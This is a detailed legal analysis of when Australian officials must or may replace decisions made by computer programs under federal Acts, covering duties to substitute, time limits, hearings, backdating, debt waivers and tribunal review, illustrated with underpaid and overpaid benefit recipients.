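The best argument for a duty to substitute comes from *Julius v Lord Bishop of Oxford* (1880), a House of Lords case, although the person seeking a duty lost. Dr Julius complained that his parish rector was using unauthorised rituals and vestments. A statute provided that "it shall be lawful" for the bishop to set up an inquiry when someone complained, but the bishop declined. Dr Julius asked for *mandamus*, a court order requiring a public official to perform a duty. He won in the first court but lost on appeal.

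Lord Cairns, the Lord Chancellor, explained that words of this kind only make an act lawful, and that they mean the same thing in every statute. But something else, such as the purpose of the power, the conditions attached to it or the people it is meant to benefit, may "couple the power with a duty". Anyone who claims that there is a duty must show what creates it. From the older cases he drew the rule that an official must use a power given for the benefit of particular people if the legislature has defined the conditions on which they are entitled to call for its use.

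Lord Blackburn said that enabling words are compulsory "whenever the object of the power is to effectuate a legal right". In one of his examples, a statute gave parish officers power to raise a local tax to repay constables who had spent their own money on parish business. The officers could not refuse, because the constables had a right to the money. Dr Julius had no comparable right. Anyone could complain under the statute he relied on, even about a trivial lapse, without risking costs, so it made sense to let the bishop choose which complaints deserved an inquiry.

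The High Court of Australia took the same approach in *Finance Facilities Pty Ltd v Federal Commissioner of Taxation* (1971), a case about a company's tax rebate. The Commissioner had to allow the rebate once satisfied that the company met the statutory conditions. According to the passage that Justice Finn quoted in *Gribbles*, context can indicate when an official must use a power, so that "the 'may' becomes a 'must'".

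The man's case fits this reasoning well. His Act sets the benefit by a formula, so he has a legal right to $469.23, and the correction would give effect to that right. Parliament's only condition on the power is that the official be satisfied that the decision is incorrect. The official is satisfied, so there seems little left to weigh. An official who knew this and left him on $200 would in effect be choosing to pay less than the Act requires, and it would be odd for Parliament to have given officials that choice.

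The argument has difficulties, though, because Lord Cairns had in mind people who are entitled to call for the power to be used, and an "incorrect" clause usually gives the affected person no right to apply. A court could infer from this that Parliament meant the power for the agency's use.

A more serious difficulty is that most of these powers also let an official make someone worse off. If "may" means "must", the official would have to reduce the woman's payment from $469.23 to $200, even if she had done nothing wrong and had planned her rent around the higher figure. Someone arguing for the man has to accept that result or explain why the same word imposes a duty in his case but not in hers. Lord Blackburn's test might explain the difference, since the man is enforcing a private right and nobody has a private right to see the woman's benefit cut. But Lord Blackburn also accepted that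 a public right could create a duty, and a court might say that taxpayers have an interest in correct payments.

The argument is even weaker where the Act allows several outcomes. An importer has no legal right to the release of a shipment merely because one biosecurity officer thinks release "more appropriate", so there is no right for the power to give effect to. A duty to substitute is therefore most plausible where the law and the facts permit only one result, which is also where the meaning of "incorrect" is least in doubt.

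### A tax error that nobody had to correct

The closest High Court authority is *Commissioner of State Revenue v ACN 005 057 349 Pty Ltd* (2017), which did not involve computers. A company owned two adjoining properties in Toorak, a suburb of Melbourne. Victoria's land tax office listed them separately, but its valuation of one already included the other, so the company paid tax on the second property twice. It overpaid a total of $363,680 from 1990 to 2002.

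The Commissioner had a power that looks very like a substitution power. Under it, he "may from time to time amend an assessment" by making the changes he thought necessary for its "completeness and accuracy". The company asked him to use this power, but he refused in 2013, mainly because the Act set a three-year limit for claiming refunds, so amending the assessments would not have produced a refund.

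Victoria's Court of Appeal held that once the Commissioner knew an assessment was wrong, he had a duty to amend it and repay the excess. It called his refusal "conscious maladministration". The High Court reversed that decision. Justices Bell and Gordon held that the power was discretionary, contrasting it with the power in *Finance Facilities*, and that knowing about the error did not create a duty to correct it. Chief Justice Kiefel and Justice Keane agreed, and added that a refund outside the statutory limit would have been unlawful because no statute authorised the spending. The company had to repay $1,248,753.38, plus interest, which it had received after winning in the Court of Appeal.

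An agency that did not want to correct the man's benefit would rely heavily on this case. The official there did not have to correct the error, even though it was obvious once found and had cost a definite sum, and the purpose of the power was to make assessments accurate.

The Court relied on the rest of the Act as well as the word "may". The Act had its own procedure for refunds, a time limit, and the only authority to pay refunds from public funds. The history of the time limit also supported the Court's decision. A Victorian court had held that a similar refund power, for stamp duty, obliged the state to repay overpaid duty however old it was, and the High Court upheld that decision in 1994. By then, Victoria's Parliament had responded by putting a three-year limit on land tax refunds. A duty to amend old assessments would have defeated the purpose of that limit.

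If a benefits Act sets no limit on correcting past payments and already authorises the spending, the main reasons for the 2017 decision don't apply, and the stamp duty case is the better comparison. If the Act has strict rules on late claims and arrears, the agency's position is much stronger. The official would have to read the Act's rules on these points before concluding whether there was a duty.

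Other courts have been more sympathetic to people who paid too much. In *Commissioner of Taxes v Tourism Holdings Ltd and Anor* (2002), the Northern Territory Court of Appeal held that a tax commissioner's duty is to collect the correct amount, "not a penny more, not a penny less". A taxpayer with a legitimate claim did not lose it just because the time to appeal had run out. The case concerned a different Act, which expressly allowed assessments to be amended within three years, and the 2017 decision makes it unsafe to treat the remark as a general rule.

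In *R v Tower Hamlets London Borough Council, ex parte Chetnik Developments Ltd*, the House of Lords considered whether a council had to refund overpaid rates, the local tax on property. According to Estates Gazette's report, the council had a discretion about refunds, but Parliament must have intended it to behave in a "high principled way", and it could keep the money only in exceptional circumstances. An English decision does not bind Australian courts, but this one offers a sensible way to read an "incorrect" clause. The official could still decide not to correct an error, which allows for the woman who relied on her overpayment, but would need an unusual reason to leave the man on $200, and a backlog of work would not qualify.

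### Section 495B and powers that nobody can be compelled to use

The Migration Act removes most of this uncertainty for visa decisions. In the June 2010 compilation of the Australian Government's *Migration Act 1958*, section 495B(2) frees the Minister from any "duty to consider" using the power, even if the applicant or anyone else asks. An applicant who holds a certificate that the program malfunctioned, and can show that the correct decision would have been better for her, still has no right to make the Minister look at the case.

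Parliament may have excluded a duty to consider in this subsection because it assumed that the duty would otherwise exist. On that reasoning, an official under the National Health Act, whose clause has no such exclusion, would have to consider a request. The argument has some force, but not much, because the Migration Act attaches almost identical words to several other powers, including section 501J, which lets the Minister replace certain tribunal decisions. The words look like a standard formula for migration law, which the drafter may have copied without thinking about computers.

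The High Court examined the same formula in *Davis v Minister for Immigration, Citizenship, Migrant Services and Multicultural Affairs* (2023). Section 351 of the Migration Act allowed the Minister to replace a tribunal's decision with a more favourable one if the Minister thought this was in the public interest. Only the Minister personally could use the power, and the Minister had no duty to consider using it. In 2016 the Minister instructed departmental officers not to refer a request unless they assessed the case as having "unique or exceptional circumstances". Officers applied that test to Mr Davis and to another applicant, known as DCM20, and referred neither request.

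Three of the judges, Chief Justice Kiefel and Justices Gageler and Gleeson, divided the power into two decisions. The Minister first decides whether to consider a case and, after considering it, whether to substitute a new decision. The Minister need not make either decision. The wording that excluded a duty meant "exactly what it says", and nobody could compel the Minister to act.

Even so, both applicants won. Parliament had given the judgement about the public interest to the Minister alone, so officers could not make it, but a test of "unique or exceptional circumstances" made them do so in practice. The Minister could have told them to apply objective criteria, or asked to see only certain kinds of case. The Court declared that the officers' decisions had exceeded the executive power of the Commonwealth, but did not order the Minister to consider either request.

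*Davis* therefore shows that a power can have legal limits even if nobody can be compelled to use it. Only the person given the power may use it or decide, in substance, not to. But the case is a poor guide to most substitution powers. Section 351 applied after a tribunal had already reviewed the case, and it let a politician depart from a lawful decision for reasons of public interest. The Minister had to explain each substitution to Parliament. An "incorrect" clause provides for correcting a mistake in an ordinary decision, usually by officials, and the test is whether the decision was right. It is hard to defend a refusal to correct a sum as the kind of political judgement at stake in *Davis*.

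The same caution applies to *FEL17 v Minister for Immigration and Multicultural Affairs* (2025), a High Court case that involved substituting a "more favourable" decision under section 417, not section 495B. Section 417 is another ministerial power to intervene after a tribunal has ruled. The applicant had sought protection, and the Assistant Minister granted a three-month visitor visa.

Section 495B falls between the two types. There is no duty to consider using it, but the Minister can delegate it. The problem in *Davis*, that officers were making a judgement reserved to one person, should therefore not arise as long as the officer who refuses has a delegation. The Minister could also make up for the missing duty with a written direction to consider every decision covered by a certificate of malfunction. As the Act stood in 2010, section 499 allowed the Minister to give written directions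 about how people use their powers, and they had to comply. This direction would probably be valid, because section 495B does not prevent anyone from considering a case.

### Looking for errors and considering them

A duty to substitute may achieve little without some way of finding errors, because it applies only once an official is "satisfied" that there is an error. Existing substitution powers do not provide a way to find them. The agriculture clauses require reasonable steps to ensure that a program decides on proper grounds, but this duty concerns the system and does not clearly oblige anyone to review past decisions.

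In the Toorak case, a revenue officer noticed the double counting in the assessments for 2008 to 2011 in March 2012, told the company that then owned the land, and sent a refund. The previous owner, a related company, worked out for itself that its own assessments from 1990 to 2002 contained the same mistake, but by then it was too late to object.

The Attorney-General's Department has raised the possibility of requiring regular internal and external audits of automated systems, supported by good records. This would come closer to a duty to look for errors. An audit that found a coding fault might cast doubt on thousands of decisions at once, and the agency would then have to decide what to do about each of them.

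The Department suggested that a new law could oblige officials to consider replacing a decision "when an error is identified", but not to replace it. It thought this would leave agencies enough flexibility, and that a person who wanted a different outcome could separately seek merits review.

It stopped there because substitution is sometimes unnecessary or inappropriate. Its example was a decision about a past event, where a new decision would not change the outcome. If a program wrongly refused a stallholder a permit for a market held last Saturday, a permit issued on Monday is no use. The example is less persuasive when the decision is about money, because a person can still be paid for a past fortnight if the Act allows the new decision to be backdated that far. Even the stallholder might want the refusal replaced if they have to disclose previous refusals in a later application.

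The case of the overpaid woman is the stronger reason for a duty to consider substituting a decision. The Department noted that some laws outside automation waive a debt where the person received the money in good faith and repayment would cause severe financial hardship. If officials had to substitute the decision in every case, they could not consider such reliance before changing it. A duty that applied only to errors that disadvantaged the person would avoid this problem, but the Department did not discuss one.

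Some existing clauses may already impose a duty to consider. Lord Blackburn said that the bishop "perhaps" had a duty "to hear and consider" Dr Julius's complaint, which the bishop had done anyway. Parliament presumably did not create a power to correct computer errors so that officials could ignore evidence of them. But that leaves open what triggers the duty. A payslip that contradicts the figure on file should be enough. A general complaint that "the computer got it wrong" probably shouldn't be, though a sensible official would ask for details. If a new law uses "identified", it should make clear whether a complaint, an audit or a pattern of tribunal losses counts, and whose knowledge matters. Otherwise a call-centre worker may know about the error for months before anyone with power to correct it does.

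### What a court could order

The remedy depends on which duty the court finds. The table applies when a person has asked an official to replace a computer-made decision and has a strong case that the decision was wrong.

| What the official did | Duty to substitute once satisfied | Duty to consider only | No duty even to consider, as in s 495B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never answered | Order to consider the request, and to substitute if satisfied | Order to consider the request | No order to act |
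| Refused because of a legal mistake, such as thinking that "incorrect" requires a software fault | Order to decide again, and to substitute if satisfied | Order to decide again | Possibly a declaration that the refusal was unlawful, but no order to reconsider |
| Agreed that the decision was wrong, but left it in place for a relevant reason | Order to substitute | Usually nothing | Nothing |

If the official has no duty to act, a failure to respond is the hardest outcome to challenge. Under section 7 of the *Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act 1977*, a person can ask a court to deal with unreasonable delay in making a decision, but only if the official has a duty to make it. If the official only has a power to substitute a decision, the agency can argue that the official did not have to make one. A duty to consider substitution would remove that argument, which is probably the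 duty's greatest practical value.

A court that finds a duty to consider will normally tell the official to consider the matter properly, and leave the result to the official. This would make little difference in the man's case, because an official who applies the formula to the payslip can reach only one conclusion about whether $200 is right. It would matter much more to an importer or to someone who lodged a late claim, because the official could consider the case lawfully and refuse again.

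An official who decides to leave an error in place should record what the error was, that they considered replacing the decision, and why replacing it was not appropriate. Without that record, it is hard to tell whether the official considered a request for correction and refused it, or whether nobody read it.

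## Making the new decision: time limits, fair hearing and date of effect

An official who has decided to correct a computer-made decision must still do so lawfully. The Act's time limit for using the power may have passed, and the person may be entitled to a hearing first. The date the new decision takes effect can matter more to the person financially than the new rate.

Suppose the program set the man's benefit at $200 a fortnight on 2 March, and the agency finds the error on 11 May, five fortnights later. His correct rate is $469.23 a fortnight, so he has lost $1,346.15. Many Acts leave out the rules that determine whether he gets any of it back.

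### Checking that the power is still open

Under section 7C of the Therapeutic Goods Act, in the Federal Register of Legislation's September 2025 compilation, the Secretary may substitute a decision only within 60 days "beginning on the day the initial decision is made". The first day counts, so the last day to replace a decision made on 2 March is 30 April. An official who adds 60 days to 2 March will get 1 May, which is a day too late. If the man's benefit came under a rule like this, an official acting on 11 May would be 11 days too late, however obvious the mistake.

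The period runs from the day the program makes the decision, even if the person hears about it a fortnight later and the agency finds the fault later still. The official must make the new decision within the period, even if a complaint arrives on day 59, and section 7C gives no one the power to extend the period.

A 60-day limit makes some sense for the decisions this power covers. In 2016, the Therapeutic Goods Administration arranged for its computer program to decide applications to list medicines, and a company will print labels and ship stock once its medicine is listed. After the 60 days, the Secretary can still use a separate power to vary an incorrect register entry, although this corrects the entry and not the decision behind it.

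The 60-day window suits a benefit much less well, and its effect depends on what the program decided. If the program made one decision on 2 March that fixed the rate until further notice, an official acting on 11 May is too late to correct any of the error. If it makes a new decision at the start of each fortnight, each decision has its own 60 days. The decision of 16 March stays open to correction until 14 May, so the official could still correct four of the five past fortnights and recover $1,076.92 for him.

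A fixed time limit works worst when the fault is in the code. If a program makes 100 decisions a day and applies a wrong rule for a year before anyone notices, a 60-day limit leaves 6,000 of its 36,500 decisions open to correction. Even if the agency stops the program at once, another 100 decisions become too old to correct on each day it spends working out what to do.

Official advice on whether new laws should set a time limit for replacing decisions has become harder to find. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2025) advised agencies that want the Office to draft a bill to consider a time limit on substituted decisions. The 2026 revision, dated 5 March, dropped that paragraph and refers agencies to the Attorney-General's Department for the current safeguards. The Department's 2024 paper weighs finality against correcting errors but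 does not suggest a period.

### Powers with no time limit

The biosecurity and imported food clauses, as Parliament passed them in 2021, set no time limit for replacing a computer-made decision. If read literally, the version on the Federal Register of Legislation would let an officer replace a program's clearance of a food shipment years after people had eaten the food.

General law still applies to these powers. Courts expect officials to use a discretion reasonably and for the purpose for which Parliament gave it, and a long delay makes both harder to show. The trigger in these clauses also helps the importer, because an officer deciding whether another decision is "more appropriate in the circumstances" has to consider the current circumstances, including what the importer has done since the clearance. If the trigger is only that the decision was incorrect, delay does not affect whether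 the trigger is met and can matter only to whether the official should use the power.

Even if the substitution power has no time limit, other parts of the Act may impose one, as the three-year limit on refunds did in the Toorak land tax case. An official with such a power should look for rules on arrears, refunds and debts before promising anything.

Most of these powers can probably be used only once for each decision, because they apply to decisions made by a computer program and the replacement is made by an official. If the official also gets the new rate wrong, they will need another power to correct it or will face the doubts about functus officio again. An official who has three weeks left to replace a decision is therefore better off taking a week to check the figures.

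### Deadlines for the original decision

Many Acts give an agency a fixed time to decide an application. If the program decides within that time and an official substitutes a new decision after the deadline, the new decision is probably not late. This is because the program's decision met the deadline, and the substitution power is separate and has its own conditions. An Act could provide otherwise, for example by applying every requirement for the original decision to its replacement.

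The 60-day window for replacing a computer-made decision can close before the time limit for deciding the original request. The therapeutic goods regulations allow 175 or 255 working days for deciding some requests to vary a register entry. If a program decided a request with the 175-day limit on the day it arrived, the window would close about six months before a human official would have had to decide it.

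Some Acts also treat a missed deadline as a decision. Under the *Freedom of Information Act 1982*, an agency that fails to decide a request in time is taken to have refused it. Other laws treat the failure as an approval. Lawyers call this a *deemed decision*, and a substitution power does not usually cover it. If a program crashes and 400 applications pass their deadline under an Act that then treats them as approved, the approvals come from the Act. They are not decisions "made by the operation of a computer program", as section 7C and similar clauses require. The agency would need some other power to deal with them, such as a power to cancel.

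An official can also create a deemed decision by accident. If the official withdraws a program's refusal on day 20 of a 30-day period, intending to decide later, the application may be undecided again while the 30 days are still running. Substitution powers let an official replace one decision with another, and it is safest to withdraw the old decision and make the new one in a single step.

The program's refusal may be legally void, for example if the program applied the wrong legal test. If the Act treats silence as approval, the applicant could argue that a void refusal is not a decision, so the deadline passed without one and the application was approved. A court might not accept this, particularly if the Act treats the program's output as the Secretary's decision. But an official who suspects a serious legal error has good reason to substitute a new decision before the original deadline.

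### Getting the facts right

The official should again work from the original documents. The current guide for agencies, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), warns that when a system fills in fields with information it collected earlier, outdated or unreliable data can enter a decision without any officer examining it. It also says that people should have a chance to dispute data from a third party.

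The official has to know what the man earned in each of the five fortnights, so entering $1,000 in the right box is not enough. If the man's hours changed in April, the official cannot work out what he should have received in May from the payslip that shows the March decision was wrong.

The official also needs the rules as they stood at the time. The Commonwealth Ombudsman advises agencies to build systems that can run earlier versions of their rules where the law requires backdated decisions. Suppose the income threshold in the man's Act rose from $200 to $220 on 1 May. His rate on the same income would rise by $10 from that date, so an official who applied the current rules to the whole period would overpay him by $10 for each earlier fortnight. If the system holds only the current rules, someone has to calculate the earlier fortnights by hand.

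### Hearing the person before making things worse

Section 7C and the two agriculture clauses do not mention a hearing, but the common law often requires one through *procedural fairness*, the duty to give a person a fair chance to be heard before an official uses a power against their interests. Courts presume that the duty applies unless the Act clearly excludes it. The Attorney-General's Department has suggested that a general law on automated decisions could either write the duty into the substitution power or leave it to the common law, with guidance for officials.

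The man needs only a minimal hearing, because he asked for the correction and stands to gain from it. The official should still ask whether he had any other income, since the answer could change the figure.

Suppose instead that on 2 March the program set the woman's rate at $469.23 rather than $200, because an officer recorded her fortnightly income as monthly. Correcting the rate would cut her benefit by more than half and might leave her with a debt. Before deciding, the official should tell her the proposed rate and when it might take effect, show her the payslip and the calculation, and give her a realistic time to answer. This is courteous, and it also catches mistakes. She may be able to show that the payslip did cover a month, in which case the officer's entry was right and the rate should not be changed.

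The Therapeutic Goods Act has two models for such a step, though neither applies to substitution. Before making certain changes to the entry for a provisionally registered medicine, the Secretary must give the company written notice with reasons and a reasonable opportunity to respond, and must take its response into account. Before removing a product that turns out not to be a therapeutic good, the Secretary must allow at least 20 working days for submissions.

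Twenty working days, or four weeks, takes up a large part of a 60-day window. For a decision made on 2 March, an official who wanted to allow that long would have to write to the person by about 1 April, or earlier if there were public holidays. An official who found the error in mid-April would have to allow less time or lose the power. The common law permits a shorter period in a simple case. If the only issue is one payslip, for example, a telephone call followed by a week to send documents may be fair. But an approaching deadline does not excuse an official from giving the person a hearing.

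If the official gives the woman two weeks to respond and payments continue at the old rate, the overpayment grows from $1,346.15 to $1,615.38. The official should tell her this, because she may prefer to answer quickly.

### Whether to consult a senior officer

In 2004 the Administrative Review Council published 27 principles for automated assistance in government decisions. According to the Attorney-General's Department, the Council also recommended that a primary decision-maker discuss a case with a senior officer before overriding an *expert system*, software that applies coded rules to a person's facts. The Department raises this consultation as a possible safeguard for substitution also, but says the need for it depends on whether the law limits automation to decisions that senior officers make.

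The Commonwealth Ombudsman's 2025 guide builds on the Council's report but does not repeat its recommendation about consulting a senior officer. The guide relies more on records and checks of authority, and says systems should be able to report who made each decision and whether that person held the necessary delegation. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's 2026 note does not mention consulting a senior officer either.

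The old advice to get a second opinion is still worth following if the correction would hurt the person, if it depends on a disputed reading of the Act, or if the same fault may have affected other people, since a junior officer may not be able to see the other files. A second opinion takes time and adds little where someone has typed a payslip figure into the wrong box. The official who holds the power has to make the decision personally. A senior officer can advise, but a decision made only because a superior ordered it may be unlawful.

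### When the new decision takes effect

The *date of effect* is the date from which a substituted decision changes a person's legal position. According to the Attorney-General's Department, most federal laws on automated decisions do not specify it. Laws that set a date for changed decisions, including decisions not originally made by a computer, often set different dates, and some Acts have complex backdating rules that vary with the power used and the outcome.

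For the two benefit recipients, the possibilities on 11 May are these:

| | 60-day window | No time limit, effective from 2 March | No time limit, effective from 11 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man, paid $200 instead of $469.23 | Stays on $200 unless another power applies | $469.23 from now on, and $1,346.15 in arrears | $469.23 from now on, and nothing for the past |
| The woman, paid $469.23 instead of $200 | Stays on $469.23 unless another power applies | $200 from now on, and an overpayment of $1,346.15 | $200 from now on, and no overpayment |

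Even if the Act doesn't specify a date, the man has a reasonable argument that the new decision should take effect from 2 March. A substituted decision takes the place of the original, and the program's decision set his rate from 2 March. The Act's formula also entitled him to $469.23 in each of those fortnights. On this view, the official is deciding in May what the Act required in March, not changing his past entitlement.

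The agency could answer that a decision ordinarily takes effect from the day an official makes it, and that Parliament includes express rules when it wants decisions backdated. That argument is stronger if the same Act has detailed rules on arrears for other kinds of changed decision but none for this kind. The agency also needs legal authority to pay the arrears, as the Toorak litigation showed.

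The woman would use the agency's own argument against backdating. Courts are reluctant to read general words as allowing an official to take away something a person has already received, so a court might accept backdating for the man but resist it for the woman. But the clause uses the same word for both of them, and an agency that refused him arrears because the Act was silent on backdating could hardly treat that silence as permission to claim a debt from her.

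Backdating can do more harm where the decision gives permission. Suppose a program lists a medicine on 2 March, and on 20 April, still within the time limit, an official substitutes a refusal. If the refusal takes effect from 2 March, the company has spent seven weeks selling an unlisted medicine and could face penalties, even though it relied on the government's own decision. If the clause does not say when a new decision takes effect, there is a strong case for reading it so that such a refusal applies only to the future.

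Until a court or Parliament settles the point, the official should state the date of effect in the decision and explain why that date applies. If the official writes only "your rate is $469.23", the payments team has to guess when that rate takes effect.

### Protecting people who relied on the original decision

The official may be right to correct the woman's rate and still have good reason not to recover the money. At $20 a fortnight, repaying $1,346.15 would take her more than two and a half years, on a benefit that has just fallen to $200.

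The debt waivers that the Attorney-General's Department suggests as a model apply where the agency's administrative error caused the debt, and also require good faith and severe financial hardship. The woman's rate came from an officer's data entry, so the error was the agency's. Good faith would depend on what she knew. She might have difficulty showing it if the decision letter gave her income as $1,000 a month and she noticed that this was wrong, but she could learn almost nothing about the error from a letter that gave only the rate. Someone who had acted just as honestly but had savings would have to repay because they would not meet the hardship requirement.

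A waiver lets the agency correct her future rate without making her repay the past overpayment, so the agency bears the cost of its own mistake. This is better than leaving the wrong decision in place out of sympathy, which would keep paying her more than the Act allows for as long as she received the benefit. But a waiver does not address every way she may have relied on the wrong rate. If she signed a year's lease because she could afford it on $469.23, cancelling the debt will not help her pay the remaining rent from a lower benefit.

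The Department's other model, found in some laws, suits permissions. It allows an agency to treat a person's non-compliant actions as if they had complied. For the medicine company, this would make its seven weeks of sales lawful but still stop further sales. Delaying the new decision's effect would also help. Under the Therapeutic Goods Act, when the Secretary removes a product because it is not a therapeutic good, the removal cannot take effect until at least 20 working days after the company is notified. A company could use that time to stop production and tell its customers.

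Delay is harder to justify if the original error puts other people at risk. The Department notes that protecting those who relied on a decision has to be balanced against other interests, including those of third parties and the public. For example, a company that has relied on a mistaken listing deserves some consideration, but it should not be allowed to sell a harmful medicine for another four weeks.

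These protections exist only where an Act provides them. Where an Act does not, an official with discretion can still consider a person's reliance on the original decision in choosing whether to replace it and, if the Act leaves the date open, when the new decision takes effect. The official cannot cancel a debt without legal authority.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman wants agencies to plan, before a system starts operating, how they will deal with errors that affect many people. The options it gives include suspending the effect of decisions, remaking them one at a time and granting large-scale waivers. An agency that starts planning only after it discovers 36,500 wrong decisions will have to choose among these options while any time limit for replacing the decisions is running.

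### Recording the reasons and giving notice

The Commonwealth Ombudsman says that a statement of reasons should typically set out the decision, the findings of fact and the evidence for them, why the decision is preferable to the alternatives, the legal power and test, and how to challenge the result. A printout of the outcome isn't enough. The statement can leave out long calculations if the system records them and the agency will supply them on request.

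Notice of a substituted decision needs to include a little more, because the person already has a letter giving a different decision. The man's notice should identify the decision of 2 March and state that the new one replaces it. It should explain that someone entered monthly income as fortnightly, show the short calculation that leads to $469.23, and give the date of effect and the arrears. The woman's notice should also address what she said at the hearing, and mention any waiver before any request for money.

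The timing of the notice can affect the validity of the decision. The majority in *Pintarich* required an outward expression as well as a conclusion. If an official reaches a conclusion on 30 April but tells nobody until 4 May, and a 60-day window closes between those dates, someone could argue that the decision was made too late. Signing a dated record and sending the notice on or before the last day is much safer.

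Then someone has to correct the data in the system. If the file still shows $1,000 as the man's fortnightly income, the program may calculate $200 again at the next payment run, and the agency would have another computer-made decision to replace.

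## How substitution works alongside merits review and the courts

The man on $200 a fortnight can take the computer's decision to the Administrative Review Tribunal (ART) without waiting for an official to correct it, if his Act allows merits review. But if he relies on a phone call to the agency, he may miss the deadline for an appeal. Once he appeals, the agency can no longer fix the mistake on its own.

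### Appealing the computer's decision directly

The substitution powers discussed so far do not require anyone to ask for a correction before appealing. The ART has no general power of review, according to a copy of its handbook on the freedom-of-information site Right to Know. It can review a decision only if an Act provides for review of that kind of decision, and the Act to check is the one under which the program made the decision. Some Acts add a step before the appeal. In social security, for example, a claimant ordinarily needs an internal review before going to the ART. The claimant has a right to that review and it ends in a decision, whereas an official may never answer a request to use a substitution power.

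A deeming rule usually helps the person appealing, because it treats the program's decision as one made by an official whose decisions the tribunal can review. But in AustLII's copy of the National Health Act, the deeming rule in section 101B applies for the purposes of "this Part", while the review provisions are in a separate Part VIIA. An agency could therefore argue that a computer's decision does not count as the Secretary's for the purposes of an appeal. That argument looks weak, because it would let people appeal a corrected decision but not the faulty one it replaced.

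A review right that covers only decisions by delegates is a more serious problem. The High Court of Australia's *Minister for Immigration and Border Protection v Makasa* (2021) describes one in the Migration Act. If a delegate of the Minister cancels a visa on character grounds, the person can apply to the tribunal. But section 495A treats a program's decision as the Minister's own, so the review right, read literally, would not cover it. An agency is unlikely to use a program for character decisions, but a drafter who put the same two provisions into a benefits Act could remove a right of appeal by accident.

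Some lawyers have doubted whether a fully automated decision can be reviewed at all. In *The Rise of Automated Decision-Making in the Administrative State*, Ng (2021) argued that such a decision was unlikely to count as a "decision" under the *Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act 1977* after *Pintarich*, which required a mental process. Ng warned that this might give agencies a perverse incentive to automate, and noted that it was unsettled whether the old tribunal could review automated decisions.

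The *Administrative Review Tribunal Act 2024* makes that second doubt easier to answer. Under section 12(2), in the Federal Register of Legislation's May 2026 compilation, if an Act provides for review of a person's decisions under a power, any decision under that power is reviewable, "whether or not it is made by the person". If nobody fits the definition of decision-maker, the tribunal's President can name one. If a program acted outside its formal arrangement, the substitution power would not be available, but the tribunal could arguably still hear an appeal under these rules. However, the note to section 12(2) refers to a "person" without authority, so an agency could reply that the rule was not written for machines.

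Ng also reported the scholar Janina Boughey's argument that a tribunal member who could not understand an automated decision might not be satisfied that it was the correct or preferable one. That seems a bigger problem for the agency than for the man, because the tribunal can work out his rate from the payslip and the Act without knowing how the program reached $200.

### Asking for a correction does not stop the clock

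Under the ART Act, the deadline for an appeal must be at least 28 days after the day of the decision, unless the Act governing the decision sets a different period. For the program's decision of 2 March, a 28-day period ends on 30 March. Nothing in the ART Act pauses that period while an official considers a request for substitution.

Suppose the man rings the agency on 20 March. An officer promises to look into it, but nobody calls back until 11 May. By then he is six weeks late for an appeal and can no longer appeal as of right. The tribunal can extend the time, even after it has run out, if that is "reasonable in all the circumstances". He would have a good case for an extension, because he complained within the period and the agency let him think it was dealing with the problem.

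It is safer to ask for the correction at once and to appeal before 30 March if no new decision has arrived. He should not appeal on the day he rings, because applying to the tribunal restricts what the agency can do. Asking on 9 March for a reply by 23 March would give the official two weeks to read a payslip and leave him a week to apply.

Many people will not know any of this. LSJ reports that in a June 2026 submission on guidance about automated decisions, Law Society committees wanted agencies to tell people whether a decision is reviewable, what the time limits are and what to do next. Some people could lose their chance to appeal if a letter only invites them to "contact us if you think this is wrong".

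### Appealing a substituted decision

A substituted decision needs its own right of appeal because it can leave the person worse off. The woman whose rate the program set too high, at $469.23, had no reason to appeal by 30 March. If an official cuts her rate to $200 on 11 May and she has no right to merits review of the new decision, she may never get an independent decision on whether her payslip covered a fortnight or a month, because a court would not ordinarily decide that question.

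The substitution power in section 101B of the National Health Act has a note that reads: "For review of a decision made in substitution, see Part VIIA." The note refers to a right of review but does not create one. The power lets the official make the new decision "under a provision of this Part", meaning the same provision as the original, so if Part VIIA allows review of decisions under that provision, it also covers the replacement. Other Acts could reach the same result without a note, but an official would have to work out that the replacement is reviewable.

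The Migration Act provides narrower review rights. It lists the decisions that the tribunal can review, and a decision to use section 495B, the power to replace a computer's decision after a malfunction, does not appear to be listed separately. This matters less than it would elsewhere because a decision under section 495B must be more favourable to the applicant, who will seldom want to appeal it.

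If the woman's substituted decision is reviewable, a 28-day period to apply, counted from 11 May, would end on 8 June. Applying would not stop the cut unless the tribunal ordered otherwise, which it can do to make the review effective. Without such an order, she would live on the lower rate while she waited. In the speech *Administrative and Judicial Review Legislation Amendment Bill 2026*, Wallace (2026), an opposition MP and former barrister, told Parliament that the tribunal finalised just 43 per cent of applications within 12 months. The difference between her two rates is $7,000 a year.

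The man may also need the new appeal period. If the official raises his rate to $469.23 on 11 May but only from that day, he does not recover the $1,346.15 he lost over the previous five fortnights. He would then have until 8 June to argue that the new decision should have taken effect from 2 March.

He would have been in a stronger position if he had appealed against the original decision of 2 March. Under section 108 of the ART Act, a tribunal decision that varies or replaces another takes effect from the date of the decision under review, unless the tribunal orders otherwise. In an appeal against the original decision, that default would favour paying his arrears, subject to any limits in the benefits Act. If he appeals against the decision of 11 May instead, the result takes effect from 11 May unless he persuades the tribunal to choose an earlier date. He could also ask for extra time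 to appeal against the original decision, since it would still govern the five past fortnights. An official who replaces a decision without backdating the new one should explain both options in the letter.

### Appealing a refusal to substitute

If the official looks at the payslip and declines to act, the man may have nothing new to appeal. The ART Act's definition of "decision" covers his refusal, because it includes "refusing to do any other act or thing", but a refusal can be reviewed only if an Act provides for it. A right to review decisions about benefit rates does not obviously cover a decision to leave a rate unchanged, and the note in section 101B mentions only decisions "made in substitution".

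Reading a general right of review to include refusals could also have odd results that Parliament probably did not intend. Under section 16 of the ART Act, if a refusal to do something is reviewable and the official is "required or permitted" to do it within a fixed period, not doing it by the end of that period counts as a refusal. Section 7C of the Therapeutic Goods Act permits substitution within 60 days. If refusals under it were reviewable, the Secretary might be taken to have refused to replace every computer-made decision that was 60 days old, including correct ones that nobody had questioned.

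It is usually sensible to appeal against the original decision, because that decision caused the loss. This is also why the missed deadline matters so much. A refusal on 11 May does not give the man another 28 days to appeal, although substituting even a slightly different rate probably does.

A person can still ask a court whether the refusal was lawful, though the court may have little power to compel an official who has no duty to act. The *Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act*, in a compilation on the Federal Register of Legislation (2023), excludes the classes of decision listed in its first schedule, which cover most decisions under the Migration Act. A visa applicant would therefore need to rely on the courts' other powers, which generally means showing a jurisdictional error.

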